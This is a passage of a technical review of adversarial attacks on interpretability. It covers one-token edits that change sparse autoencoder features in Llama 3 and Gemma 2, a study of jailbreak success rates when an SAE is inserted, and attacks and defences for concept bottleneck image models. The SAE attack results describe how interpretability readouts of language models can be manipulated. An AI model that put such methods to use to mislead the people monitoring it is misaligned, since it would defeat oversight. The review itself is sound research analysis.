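The main experiments used two open language models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with an SAE of about 131,000 features on one of its later layers. The prompt "The previous sentence is about" followed each text and was meant to make the model's activations summarise the whole text.

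The attacks differed in three ways, which gives eight combinations:

- **The edit.** The attacker either added a token at the end or replaced one token in the text.
- **The aim.** An untargeted attack tried to make the features differ as much as possible from the original ones. A targeted attack tried to make them resemble the features of a particular unrelated text.
- **The measure.** Some tests looked at the whole representation, using the share of the most active features that two texts had in common. Others looked at whether the attack could switch one chosen feature on or off.

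The first version gives these results for 300 news headlines, with one token added or replaced:

| Result | Llama 3, added | Llama 3, replaced | Gemma 2, added | Gemma 2, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: fall in overlap with the original | 82% | 78% | 86% | 74% |
| Targeted: relative rise in overlap with the unrelated text | 65% | 26% | 56% | 25% |
| Untargeted: feature switched on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
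| Untargeted: feature switched off | 24% | 28% | 28% | 29% |
| Targeted: feature switched on | 60% | 57% | 63% | 64% |
| Targeted: feature switched off | 95% | 88% | 84% | 92% |

A text overlaps fully with itself, so a fall of 82% leaves 18% of the most active features in place. The figures for the targeted attack are harder to interpret because they are relative to the overlap before the attack. For Llama 3, on sentences about art and science where the targeted attack could add three tokens, the text shared 32% of these features with the unrelated text before the attack and 57% after it.

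In the targeted tests on single features, Li and colleagues chose features that were on for one text and off for the other, so they knew that some input could switch them. In the untargeted tests, they tried to switch on the least active features and switch off the most active ones. They suspect that many of the least active features are dead, meaning that no input can activate them, and that many of the most active are almost always on. Such features would resist attack but wouldn't help distinguish one text from another.

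#### Ordinary edits and other models

To see how much the features change without an attack, the researchers had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The most active features overlapped with those of the original text by 66% to 73% on average, so a harmless edit changed about three in ten of them. These edits didn't switch any of the individually chosen features on or off.

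The measure may exaggerate the instability because it counts a barely active feature as much as a dominant one. Weak features that drop in and out of the list could account for much of the change. Still, the attacks clearly changed more of the list than the synonyms did, leaving only about 20% of it in place. An attacked text also shared almost as many features with its unrelated target as a text shared with a reworded version of itself, though the overlap was about 15 percentage points lower.

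Attacks built on one language model also had some effect on the other. Untargeted attacks built on Llama 3 reduced the overlap by about 45% on Gemma 2, compared with 85% to 89% on Llama 3. The 45% drop is not much larger than the drop of about 30% that a synonym causes, and an out-of-place word would probably reduce the overlap more than a synonym even if nobody had optimised it.

Targeted attacks with added tokens transferred better. They raised the overlap with the target by 46% to 49% on the second model, about two thirds of their original effect. General damage can't easily explain a shift towards one particular text. The added tokens may refer to the target's subject, and the second model may encode their meaning. In that case, part of the change in features is a correct response to the new text.

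#### Whether the language model or the SAE is fragile

An SAE computes its features from the language model's activations, so the features can change only if the activations do. When the features change a lot, the SAE might have amplified a slight change in the activations, or the language model's own representation of the text might have changed a lot.

Li and colleagues tried to separate the two with linear probes, simple classifiers that each predict one property directly from the activations. The properties were whether a prompt is harmful, whether a headline is about business, whether a text is positive, and whether it concerns art or the humanities. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 attacked texts per probe, the share of cases in which the probe missed the property rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks left the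 language model's representation largely intact.

This supports the narrower conclusion that broad properties such as topic survive. The SAE's features are much finer, and they could change in the language model without affecting a probe for "business". The test also counts only missed properties, so a probe that had begun to detect the property in every input would pass. Training probes for the same fine concepts as the SAE features would give a closer comparison.

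In experiments reported in the appendix of the first version, the untargeted attacks worked better in deeper layers, where they reduced the overlap by up to 94%. Li and colleagues attribute this trend to the language model, not the SAE, and suggest that small changes to the input can cause disproportionate changes in the activations of deeper layers. If they are right, the SAE isn't the only source of the instability.

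They also compared the language models' summaries of the texts before and after an attack. The added tokens rarely affected the summaries. In one of the exceptions, an attack added "differential geometry" and another token to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, and Gemma 2 then described the sentence as being about differential geometry.

### How much one token changes the meaning

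A change in the features is an error only if the meaning of the text stayed roughly the same. Li and colleagues make this an explicit assumption. Let d_x be the number of single-token edits needed to turn one text into another, and d_c the difference between their true meanings, as an ideal list of concepts would record it. They assume that there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for any two texts,

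L₁ · d_x ≤ d_c ≤ L₂ · d_x

The right-hand side limits how much each edit can change the meaning. The left-hand side requires every edit to change the meaning at least a little, and texts with very different wording to differ greatly in meaning.

The left-hand side is false for paraphrases. Two sentences can have hardly a word in common and still mean the same thing. However, the experiments don't depend on it. A targeted attack turns a text x₁ into x₁′, whose features resemble those of an unrelated text x₂. For this to be an error, x₁′ must still differ in meaning from x₂. If differences in meaning behave like distances, a one-token attack satisfies

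d_c(x₁′, x₂) ≥ d_c(x₁, x₂) − d_c(x₁, x₁′) ≥ d_c(x₁, x₂) − L₂

The researchers chose x₁ and x₂ to be unrelated, so d_c(x₁, x₂) is large. As long as L₂ is small, x₁′ stays far from x₂ in meaning.

L₂ isn't always small. Replacing "recommends" with "opposes" in "the surgeon recommends the operation" reverses the meaning with one token, and a good set of features should change with it. Li and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that small edits typically change meaning only slightly, but their attack searches for the token that changes the features most, which favours tokens that change the meaning a lot. In the statue example, a feature for mathematics should switch on, because the attacked text mentions differential geometry.

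The synonym test depends less on this assumption, since the meaning hardly changes, but its effect was also the smallest. Stronger evidence comes from features clearly connected to a word that the attack left alone. Li and colleagues took some from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features with descriptions and examples. One responds to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". Its strongest example was a sentence about a man who was stabbed several times, grabbed a radio and hurled it against a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" made the sentence odd and switched the feature off at "hurled". The man still hurls the radio, so the feature failed, however much the rest of the sentence changed. But the researchers report only a few such cases and no success rate.

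In the published version, Li and colleagues add that their results are not a final judgment against SAEs, and suggest that later work could filter out the unreliable features. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (April 2026) cite these attacks in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, but study jailbreaks, in which an attacker adds text to a prompt to make a language model produce harmful output. They inserted an SAE into the model, without filtering its features, so that the later layers received the reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activations h. Across six models, the median success rate of one attack fell from 55% to 19%, even though the attacker could compute gradients through the SAE.

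This neither replicates nor contradicts the earlier result, because the two attacks have different goals. Li and colleagues' attacker only has to change which features are active, while a jailbreak also has to produce a particular kind of output after passing through the SAE. An SAE may therefore make a language model harder to jailbreak even if the SAE's features describe the text unreliably.

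## Training models whose concepts resist attack

If gaps in the training data make the concept network g easy to attack, one remedy is adversarial training, which fills them by adding attacked pictures with correct annotations. Other defences try to keep the label stable even if the concept scores change. This leaves the explanation unprotected and can give an attacker more room to change the concepts.

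### Robust Concept Learning

Sinha and colleagues proposed a form of adversarial training called Robust Concept Learning (RCL). It has an inner loop that creates attacked pictures and an outer loop that trains on them:

1. The inner loop starts from a training picture x with annotated concepts c and repeatedly applies x̃ ← x̃ + η · sign(∇E(g(x̃), c)). Here E is the total concept error and η is the step size. The result looks like the original, because no pixel may change by more than the budget, but g gets its concepts wrong.
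2. The outer loop adjusts the model's weights to lower a weighted sum of three errors: the label error on x, the concept error on x, and the concept error on x̃.
3. In the hybrid version, only g learns during the first half of training. In the second half, g and f, the step from concepts to label, learn together at a lower learning rate.

The paper's text and pseudocode differ on the third error. The pseudocode uses the label error on x̃, which would train the model to keep its label, not its concepts, unchanged under attack. The label error would also make little sense in the first half of training, when f still has its initial weights. The version in the text is probably intended.

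The table compares RCL with ordinary training. The last two columns show errors without an attack.

| Training | Erasure success: digits | Erasure success: birds | Erasure success: X-rays | Overlap after confounding: birds | Wrong labels: birds | Wrong concepts: birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 0.20 | 19% | 13% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 0.23 | 24% | 7% |
| Hybrid schedule without RCL | 51% | 59% | 54% | 0.25 | 21% | 11% |
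| RCL, joint | 22% | 32% | 5% | 0.49 | 27% | 19% |
| RCL, hybrid | 18% | 23% | 1% | 0.54 | 28% | 18% |

Most of the improvement comes from the attacked pictures, since the hybrid schedule does little on its own. Even with RCL, a confounding attack removed 39% of a bird's original concepts. The result for introduction attacks on birds is unclear. In the main table, the figure falls from 31% to 23% with the hybrid schedule, while the appendix lists 7% for RCL with the same budget. Both the 7% and the retention figure next to it are identical to the confounding results, so they may be a copying error.

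RCL also makes the bird model less accurate. It mislabels 28% of pictures, compared with 19% for joint training, and gets 18% of the concepts wrong, compared with 7% for sequential training. If a bird typically has about 20 of the 112 concepts, a model that marked every concept as absent would also get 18% wrong. The RCL model can't be marking every concept as absent, because it still labels 72% of the birds correctly, but many of its explanations are probably wrong even without an attack.

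The attacks used for testing had different goals from the training attack but used the same method. The training attack increases the total concept error and ignores the label, while the erasure, introduction and confounding attacks are meant to leave the label unchanged. All four follow the sign of the gradient and limit the change to each pixel. Confounding is especially close to the training attack because both are meant to make the whole concept list wrong. The results therefore show resistance to attacks similar to the training attack, but they don't show how RCL would perform against a black-box attack or one that measures the size of the change differently.

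The attacks may have been too weak. On X-rays, confounding attacks changed the concept scores by an average of 0.57 with joint training and 0.0019 with RCL, a 300-fold difference. This could mean that RCL made the concept scores very stable near the training images. It could also be gradient masking, in which training makes the gradient useless to an attacker although harmful perturbations still exist.

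On birds, erasure success against RCL rose only to 36% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn every pixel mid-grey and remove the bird entirely. The attack also had to keep each picture's label, which explains some of the failures, since an all-grey picture can have only one label. A weak search for successful changes could explain others.

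### SPECTRA and its impossible numbers

Sridhar's SPECTRA adds a stability term to the training loss, meant to increase the smallest concept shift that changes the predicted label. Sridhar tested it on 15 bird species with 312 concepts and claims that this minimum shift grew from 0.46 to over 4,200 while accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the original.

These two results come from different models:

| λ_s | Accuracy | Reported shift |
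|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236 |
| 0.1 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 0.3 | 54.9% | 49 million |

The model with a shift of 4,250 lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy. The model Sridhar recommends, with λ_s = 0.083, lost 2.0 points, but its shift is only 14.30. Sridhar also reports that "attackability" fell by 86% at this setting, but attackability is 1 divided by the shift, so it isn't separate evidence.

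A shift of 4,250 is far beyond the limit of about 17.7 for lists of 312 scores between 0 and 1. The smallest shift that changes a picture's label can't exceed this limit, because replacing the picture's concept list with that of a picture the model labels differently would change the label. Such a picture always exists, since a model that correctly labels 61.6% of pictures from 15 species must be using more than one label. The limit therefore applies to every picture, and so to the average.

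A shift of 4,250 would be possible if the scores had no upper limit, but it wouldn't demonstrate robustness. Multiplying all the scores by 10,000 and dividing the weights of f by 10,000 would make every shift 10,000 times larger without changing how the model responds to a picture.

Even a distance of 14.30 is hard to believe. Each of the 312 scores adds at most 1 to the squared distance, and 14.30² is about 204.5, so two lists that far apart must differ in at least 205 scores. Yet Sridhar reports that the stability term leaves fewer concepts active. If each picture had 20 active concepts, two lists could be at most √40, or about 6.3, apart.

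A likely cause is the tie that the paper's main algorithm imposes on the other classes. Consider three species with the scores

A = c₁

B = 1 − c₁

C = c₁ + 0.001c₂ − 0.5

For the concepts (0.6, 0.5), the label is A. Lowering c₁ to 0.49, a shift of 0.11, changes it to B. But for A and C to tie, 0.001c₂ has to equal 0.5, so c₂ has to rise from 0.5 to 500. The algorithm would report a shift of about 500 for a label that is easy to change. Such large values can arise when one of the required ties depends on a very small difference between weights.

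#### From concept shifts to pixel attacks

Even a genuinely longer concept shift might not require a larger change to the picture. Sridhar's "monotonic transfer" theorem claims that it does, but the earlier two-pixel example contradicts this, because the Lipschitz constant L gives only a minimum pixel change. A valid version would also need a maximum. Suppose the attacker can always produce a shift δ_c with a pixel change of at most ‖δ_c‖/M, for some constant M. The necessary pixel change p then satisfies

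‖δ_c‖/L ≤ p ≤ ‖δ_c‖/M

A longer shift is certain to require a larger perturbation only if it is more than L/M times as long as the shorter one. In the two-pixel example, L is 10 and M is 1, so the longer shift would have to be more than ten times as long. Comparing a model before and after SPECTRA is even harder, because training can change both constants.

Sridhar shows only two examples of attacks on the pixels, one with PGD and one with noise, which are too few to settle the matter. In both, the perturbation changes the undefended model's label but not the SPECTRA model's. Each example gives both models' outputs for the same perturbed picture, which suggests that the attack targeted the undefended model. Sridhar reports no success rate for attacks built against SPECTRA itself.

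SPECTRA also isn't designed to keep the concepts correct. If it worked as intended, an attacker could change the concepts further before the label changed.

### Neural probabilistic circuits

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, also accept that an attack may change the concepts. Their models group concepts into attributes, such as colour, with possible values such as red and blue. A neural network estimates the probability of each value, and a probabilistic circuit, a model of how attributes and classes occur together, supplies the probability of each class for every combination a = (a₁, …, a_K). The neural probabilistic circuit (NPC) then computes

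P(y | x) = Σ_a P(a₁ | x) · … · P(a_K | x) · P(y | a)

Chen and Zhao prove that the class probabilities can't change by more than the sum of the changes in the attribute probabilities. They measure change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If an attack changes each of three attributes by 0.05, the class probabilities change by at most 0.15. This holds because the class probabilities given the attributes, P(y | a), sum to 1, so the circuit can't amplify a change in the attributes. A linear step from concept scores to class scores can amplify small changes if its weights are large.

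Chen and Zhao's bound on robustness depends only on the attribute network, and they conclude that robustness itself does too. But actual robustness can also depend on the circuit, since a circuit that ignored the attributes would never change its answer. The bound holds for any fixed table that assigns class probabilities to attribute combinations, not just for probabilistic circuits.

Their improved model, RNPC, tolerates some wrong attributes. Suppose a no-entry sign has the attributes (red, circle, slash). An attack that changes "red" to "blue" produces a combination that the ordinary NPC may not associate with any sign. RNPC counts it as no-entry if it is close enough to the correct combination. If combinations from different classes differ in at least d attributes, each class can absorb

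r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

wrong attributes without overlapping another class, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

In one test, models had to predict the sum of five digits shown in a picture. The attacker targeted one digit at a time, changing each pixel by up to 0.11, which reduced accuracy on that digit to nearly 0%. NPC's accuracy on the sum fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. Both were more than 99% accurate without an attack. On synthetic faces, however, RNPC did about as well as NPC. On traffic signs, it lost its advantage over ordinary CBMs when the attack budget was large, because attacking one attribute made the network misclassify others too. Adversarial training of the attribute network reduced this effect.

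The datasets favour RNPC. Chen and Zhao allowed only ten of the 100,000 possible five-digit combinations, chosen so that any two differ in all five digits, which gives r = 2. The original traffic sign dataset has classes that differ in only one attribute, so r = 0 and RNPC can't tolerate any errors. Chen and Zhao obtained r = 1 by selecting some of the signs and grouping them into four broad classes.

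The attacks also targeted the attributes rather than RNPC's final decision. An attacker who knows the rule could push several attributes towards a combination that belongs to another class. Chen and Zhao attacked up to five digits at once, and RNPC's advantage generally shrank when they attacked more than r digits. But those attacks maximised attribute errors without aiming for another class.

A theorem compares upper bounds on total variation distance for NPC and RNPC, assuming that noise in the attribute network limits how much its probabilities can change. For five digits, NPC's bound is 50,000 times RNPC's. But total variation distance never exceeds 1, so most of that difference has no practical meaning. A higher upper bound also doesn't prove that NPC is less robust.

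Another experiment shows why stability alone is a poor goal. When Chen and Zhao set r to 5, every combination of digits belonged to every class. The attack then had no effect, but the model was only 29.9% accurate even without it.

RNPC has the same limitation as SPECTRA for someone who reads the explanation. An attack can leave the label "no entry" unchanged but change the sign's predicted color to blue, because RNPC protects the label by tolerating changes to up to r attributes.

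### Rules and certificates

Sinha and Zhang compared improved CBM designs on six known weaknesses, including fragility to perturbations, and found none that addressed all six. More recent work hasn't done so either. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) reports that randomized smoothing, which averages a model's output over noisy copies of its input, improved accuracy under attacks on both internal activations and concept scores, but this is again the accuracy of the label, not of the concepts.

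Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose training a network on pictures perturbed to make it break a logical rule, such as "if a sign isn't octagonal, it isn't a stop sign". Their method attaches simple concept classifiers to an existing network and searches for these perturbations. The search can follow the gradient of a violation score, (1 − o) · s, where o and s are the scores for "octagonal" and "stop sign". If both are 0.9, the violation is 0.09. If an attack lowers o to 0.1 and leaves s unchanged, the violation rises to 0.81.

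Dankworth and Schwalbe's approach attacks a picture so that it keeps its label but loses a concept that the label requires, much as in an erasure attack. The approach could therefore extend adversarial training to networks without a concept bottleneck, but it wouldn't protect concepts that no rule covers. Dankworth and Schwalbe present its benefits for training as hypotheses.

Unlike a test, a certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget can succeed. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) does this for gradient-based explanations with interval analysis. The calculation starts with the range of values the attacker can give each pixel, then works out a range for every unit in the network and finally for every entry of the gradient. The true values must lie within these ranges for any attack within the budget.

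In a CBM, the explanation consists of concept scores, so the calculation wouldn't need the gradient. Suppose a concept score is 2x₁ − x₂, its threshold is 0.5, and a picture has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3. The score is 0.9. If each pixel can change by at most 0.05, the score can change by at most 2 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15. It stays at or above 0.75, so no attack within that limit can erase the concept. In deep networks, the calculated ranges tend to widen at each layer, because the calculation assumes that all units can reach their extremes together. It may then fail to certify a concept even when no attack within the limit could erase it.

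There has been some work on certifying concept explanations. Sinha and colleagues cite *Towards Automating Model Explanations with Certified Robustness Guarantees* (Huai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) as an attempt to learn more robust concepts. RCL has no certified robustness guarantee.

### What a convincing test would need

A test of a defence has to attack what the defence claims to protect. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) describes a variant of TCAV as robust after an attack on handwritten digits, but that attack tried to change the model's prediction, not the explanation. A proper test of RNPC's labels would attack its final class scores, and a test of SPECTRA would design pixel attacks against the SPECTRA model itself. Testing the explanations would also require attacks that try to change the concepts while keeping the label the same.

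Researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* warns that similar defences for predictions have failed against attackers who adapted to them. Researchers should run gradient attacks for many steps from several random starting points, and also try black-box attacks and random noise. If either of these does more damage than the gradient attack, gradient masking is likely. The attack's success rate should also approach 100% as its budget grows, at least when the attacker doesn't have to preserve the label.

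Researchers should test all models on the same images and count every annotated concept, including those that the defended model misses without an attack. Otherwise, a model could look robust because it reports only the concepts it detects with the highest confidence. Researchers also need to report how often the label stayed the same, and give accuracy and robustness for the same trained model.

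Attacks and certificates are most informative together. If the best attack within a given budget erases 23% of the concepts, and a certificate guarantees that 50% cannot be erased within that budget, then between 23% and 50% can be erased.

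## Comparing models with and without a concept layer

A concept layer might make a model's label harder to attack even if the concepts are easy to change. Testing this requires comparing the CBM with an ordinary network that matches it in everything except the concepts. Two studies have made this comparison, one with pixel attacks and one with generated images, and their conclusions differ.

### Pixel attacks on matched networks

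*Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequential CBM, a joint CBM and an ordinary network. All three had the same architecture, in which g feeds a narrow layer and f computes the label from it. The ordinary network learned from labels alone, so the units in its narrow layer had no assigned meaning. The data were handwritten digits and the bird photographs with 112 concepts.

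The attacker used white-box PGD to change the label. On digits, the sequential CBM, the joint CBM and the ordinary network were about equally accurate without an attack. Once the budget exceeded 0.1, the sequential CBM led the joint CBM by 2.15% and the ordinary network by 3.67%, presumably in percentage points. On birds, the ordinary network was the most accurate without an attack and at budgets from 0.0005 to 0.001. The sequential CBM overtook it at larger budgets, and at 0.005 it led the joint CBM by 9.03% and the ordinary network by 10.7%.

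These budgets are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.005 is a fortieth of the limit Sinha and colleagues used to change bird concepts.

Adversarial training, in which all three models trained on attacked pictures, reversed the result on birds, and the ordinary network led both CBMs by about 9%. It was also more robust to budgets not used in training and to two attacks not used in training: C&W, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between labels. On digits, the ordinary network did slightly better against PGD, while the joint CBM usually did best against C&W.

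Rasheed and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network adapts better because it isn't tied to a fixed set of concepts, but they still conclude that CBMs are inherently more robust. However, anyone who expects attacks would probably use adversarial training, which favours the ordinary network on birds.

### The information-filtering explanation

According to Rasheed and colleagues, a concept layer filters out details that don't matter for the label, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. They measure the vulnerability of a model F by the length of its gradient, ‖∇F(x)‖. For a CBM, F(x) = f(g(x)), so by the chain rule this gradient is the product of the gradients of g and f. They argue that both gradients are small because g keeps only relevant information.

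The chain rule applies equally to the ordinary network, which is also written as f(g(x)). Training on concept labels doesn't directly limit the slope of g, because correct scores on real pictures don't determine how the scores respond to small changes in those pictures.

They also try to measure how much information the concepts filter out. Let H(Y | X) be the uncertainty about the label Y that remains when the picture X is known, and H(Y | X, C) the uncertainty when the concepts C are known too. Their measure is

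ΔI = H(Y | X, C) − H(Y | X)

But the CBM computes C from X, so C adds no information once X is known. The two terms are therefore equal, and ΔI is zero for every CBM. Even a better measure would not settle the question, because a layer can carry little information and still be sensitive to small changes. For example, a yes-or-no concept carries at most one bit, but a tiny change to a picture near the threshold can flip it.

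The ordinary network has the same narrow layer, so compressing the picture into a few numbers can't explain the CBM's advantage. If the advantage is real, it must come from training on concept labels. This training might help, for example, by making g rely on the wing instead of an incidental detail that separates the species, but the experiments don't test this.

Information bottleneck models learn to compress their input without using named concepts. Earlier studies had found them more robust than adversarially trained models. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) tested them with a wider range of white-box attacks and found that compression alone was not a strong defence. Gradient masking had probably inflated the earlier results.

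### Weak attacks and masked gradients

The same problem could affect the CBM results. Rasheed and colleagues don't say how many steps their PGD attack took, and report no black-box attack or check for gradient masking. A weak attack makes every model look more robust, but not necessarily by the same amount.

Concept training could plausibly mask gradients. If the concept scores pass through a sigmoid, which flattens out near 0 and 1, a score close to either end passes back almost no gradient. The digit models could also mask gradients at the output. According to the paper, their ten class scores pass through ReLU units, so an attack gets no gradient from a rival class whose score is zero.

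*Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) lists the usual checks for masked gradients: black-box attacks, attacks without a budget, and a test of whether single-step attacks do less damage than multi-step ones, as they should. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds noise inside the network and passes a standard five-point checklist, even though masked gradients account for most of its apparent robustness.

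A useful test would be to attack the ordinary network and check whether the resulting images fool the sequential CBM more often than a direct attack does.

### Changing pictures through a generator

*Interpretable but Fragile?*, by Hanwei Zhang and colleagues, avoids pixel changes altogether. The experiments use a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into a picture. An added encoder and decoder make the generator pass through a list of concepts c on the way:

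z → features → c → features → picture

There are two ways to change the picture. A latent change adds random noise of length at most ε to z, which gradually alters the whole picture. A concept flip edits c, which lists two numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". It swaps the two numbers of a randomly chosen concept, and the generator then draws the picture from the edited list.

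Zhang and colleagues compared a pretrained ResNet-50 with a post-hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer to an already trained network, in this case the same ResNet-50. They tested both models on generated pictures of birds with 15 concepts and on RIVAL-10, which has ten everyday classes and 18 concepts. They kept only pictures that both models labelled the same way and used the shared label as the reference.

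They used three measures:

- The concept flip rate is the average number of the generator's concepts that change between present and absent.
- The prediction flip rate is the share of pictures whose predicted label changes.
- Decision function sensitivity is the average distance ‖r(x̃) − r(x)‖, where r(x) is the CBM's own list of concept scores for a picture x, and x̃ is the changed picture.

The results for birds were as follows.

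| Change | Generator concepts flipped | Labels flipped: ordinary | Labels flipped: CBM | Movement of the CBM's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, ε = 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 |
| Latent, ε = 0.1 | 0.79 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 1.59 |
| Latent, ε = 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 3.26 |
| Latent, ε = 0.5 | 3.15 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 4.08 |
| Latent, ε = 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 4.84 |
| One flip | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 |
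| Two flips | 2 | 58.4% | 60.9% | 2.57 |
| Five flips | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
| Ten flips | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 |

The CBM's labels flipped more often in all nine rows, and each difference had a p-value below 0.05 before correction. Running nine tests makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance, so the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. After this correction, only the difference for five flips remained significant, at p = 0.032. The other p-values ranged from 0.073 to 0.098.

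Even the corrected values may be too low, because the test treats the five samples of 200 pictures as independent when they could overlap. The same two trained models were also tested on every sample, so the results can't show whether another pair would differ in the same way.

A flipped label isn't always a mistake. If the generator changes the colour of a bird's wing and breast, the new picture may look like another species. The flip rates therefore measure how sensitive the models are, not how often they are wrong.

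The number of flipped concepts doesn't predict label changes well. Five flips changed 80.1% of the CBM's labels, while latent noise with ε = 0.5 flipped about three concepts and changed 87.8%. How far the CBM's own concept scores move is a better predictor. Sorting the nine rows by this movement also sorts them by the CBM's flip rate, except for one swap. This is expected because the CBM computes its label from those scores.

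RIVAL-10 was too easy to show a difference between the models. Latent noise changed at most 0.02% of labels, and even ten flips changed about 6% for both models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested PixPNet, an interpretable model that compares parts of a picture with learned examples. Its labels flipped more often than the ordinary network's in all four settings they report.

### Randomized smoothing and certified radii

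Random changes don't show what a deliberate attacker could do. Randomized smoothing can guarantee that no change within a certain distance will succeed, but the guarantee applies to a modified classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times, labels each noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. If one label is much more common than the others, a small shift of the input can't change the output, because the noisy copies before and after the shift are so similar.

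For the latent code, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning label gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, the vote can't change within the certified radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.128.

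For concepts, the noise flips each one with probability ρ, and the radius is a number of flips. Suppose the attacker flips d concepts before the noise is added. The probability that exactly m of these d concepts end up different from the original is P_m without the attack and Q_m with it:

P_m = (d choose m) · ρ^m · (1 − ρ)^(d−m)

Q_m = (d choose m) · ρ^(d−m) · (1 − ρ)^m

In the worst case, the winning label gets its votes from the outcomes that the attack makes rarest. Let L_d(p) be the smallest share that a label with share p can have after the attack. The largest share a rival can have is then U_d(p) = 1 − L_d(1 − p). The vote is safe from d flips if

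L_d(p_A) > U_d(p_B)

For a single flip, with ρ below 0.5 and p at least 1 − ρ, this works out as

L₁(p) = ρ + (p − (1 − ρ)) · (1 − ρ)/ρ

With ρ = 0.1, a label with 95% of the votes keeps at least 0.1 + 0.05 × 9 = 55% after one flip, so it still wins. A label with 94% is guaranteed to keep only 46%, so a label may need more than 94% of the votes to be certified against even one flip.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the shares from 1,000 noisy copies per picture and used cautious bounds, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence. On birds, the ordinary network had the larger average latent radius at all four noise levels. At σ = 0.1, for example, the average radius was 0.103 for the ordinary network and 0.092 for the CBM. The vote matched the reference label for 81.7% of pictures with the ordinary network and 77.2% with the CBM.

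The concept certificates for birds had an average radius of at most 0.009 flips, so fewer than one in a hundred correctly labelled birds was certified against even a single flip. Differences between such small values are weak evidence of which model is more robust.

On RIVAL-10, both models had a latent radius of about 2.46σ at every noise level. This is close to the largest radius that 1,000 unanimous votes can certify, so it mostly reflects the number of noisy copies.

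All these certificates apply to the vote, not to the original classifier. They measure distance in the generator's latent code or concept list, so they guarantee nothing about pixel changes to a real photograph.

### Attacks through the generator

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the bird models with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They used it to search for changes to the latent code or the generator's concept list that would alter the label. With budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, the concept attacks presumably shifted concept values slightly instead of flipping them completely. The table shows the share of labels that did not change, with and without smoothing.

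| Attack on | Budget | Ordinary | CBM | Ordinary, smoothed | CBM, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| Concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71% |
| Concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The CBM was more robust than the model without a concept layer to latent changes, but less robust to concept changes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept layer is both a filter and a new point of attack. But the attacker changed the generator's concepts, not the CBM's, and both models received only the finished picture, so the attack had no special access to the CBM's concept layer. The CBM may depend more on the properties that the generator's concepts control.

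Sridhar also argues that a concept layer gives attackers a new target, but tested only CBMs. An attacker who can change only the pixels can alter the concepts only through g, just as they can alter a hidden layer of an ordinary network only through the layers before it. Sridhar's formula for the smallest shift that changes the label also applies to the last hidden layer of any network that ends in a linear step. However, if users can overwrite the concept scores, an attacker could too, so the concept layer does add a point of access in that case.

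The CBM's better resistance to latent attacks is also uncertain. Random latent noise changed its labels more often than the ordinary network's, while the gradient attack changed them less often. This resistance may be real, since a model's average sensitivity can differ from its worst case, but masked gradients in the CBM would produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as a stress test rather than a head-to-head comparison. The percentages are reported in steps of 0.5, which suggests they used 200 pictures. If so, the gap of 3 percentage points for concept attacks at the larger budget amounts to only six pictures.

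Smoothing helped both models in every row. However, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* recommends testing randomised defences with attacks that average the gradient over many random draws, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their attacks did this.

### Similar classes and longer concept lists

To make RIVAL-10 harder, Zhang and colleagues added classes either similar or dissimilar to the original ten. They conclude that class similarity most influenced which model was more robust. With ten similar classes added, latent noise with ε = 0.3 changed 8.0% of the ordinary network's labels and 6.1% of the CBM's. With ten dissimilar classes, it changed less than 1% of either model's labels. They therefore suggest that CBMs are particularly useful when classes are similar.

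Their other results don't support this advice. With DenseNet-161 in place of ResNet-50, the same test with similar classes changed 6.7% of the ordinary network's labels and 10.0% of the CBM's. The CBM's labels also flipped more often on the bird species, which are very similar to one another.

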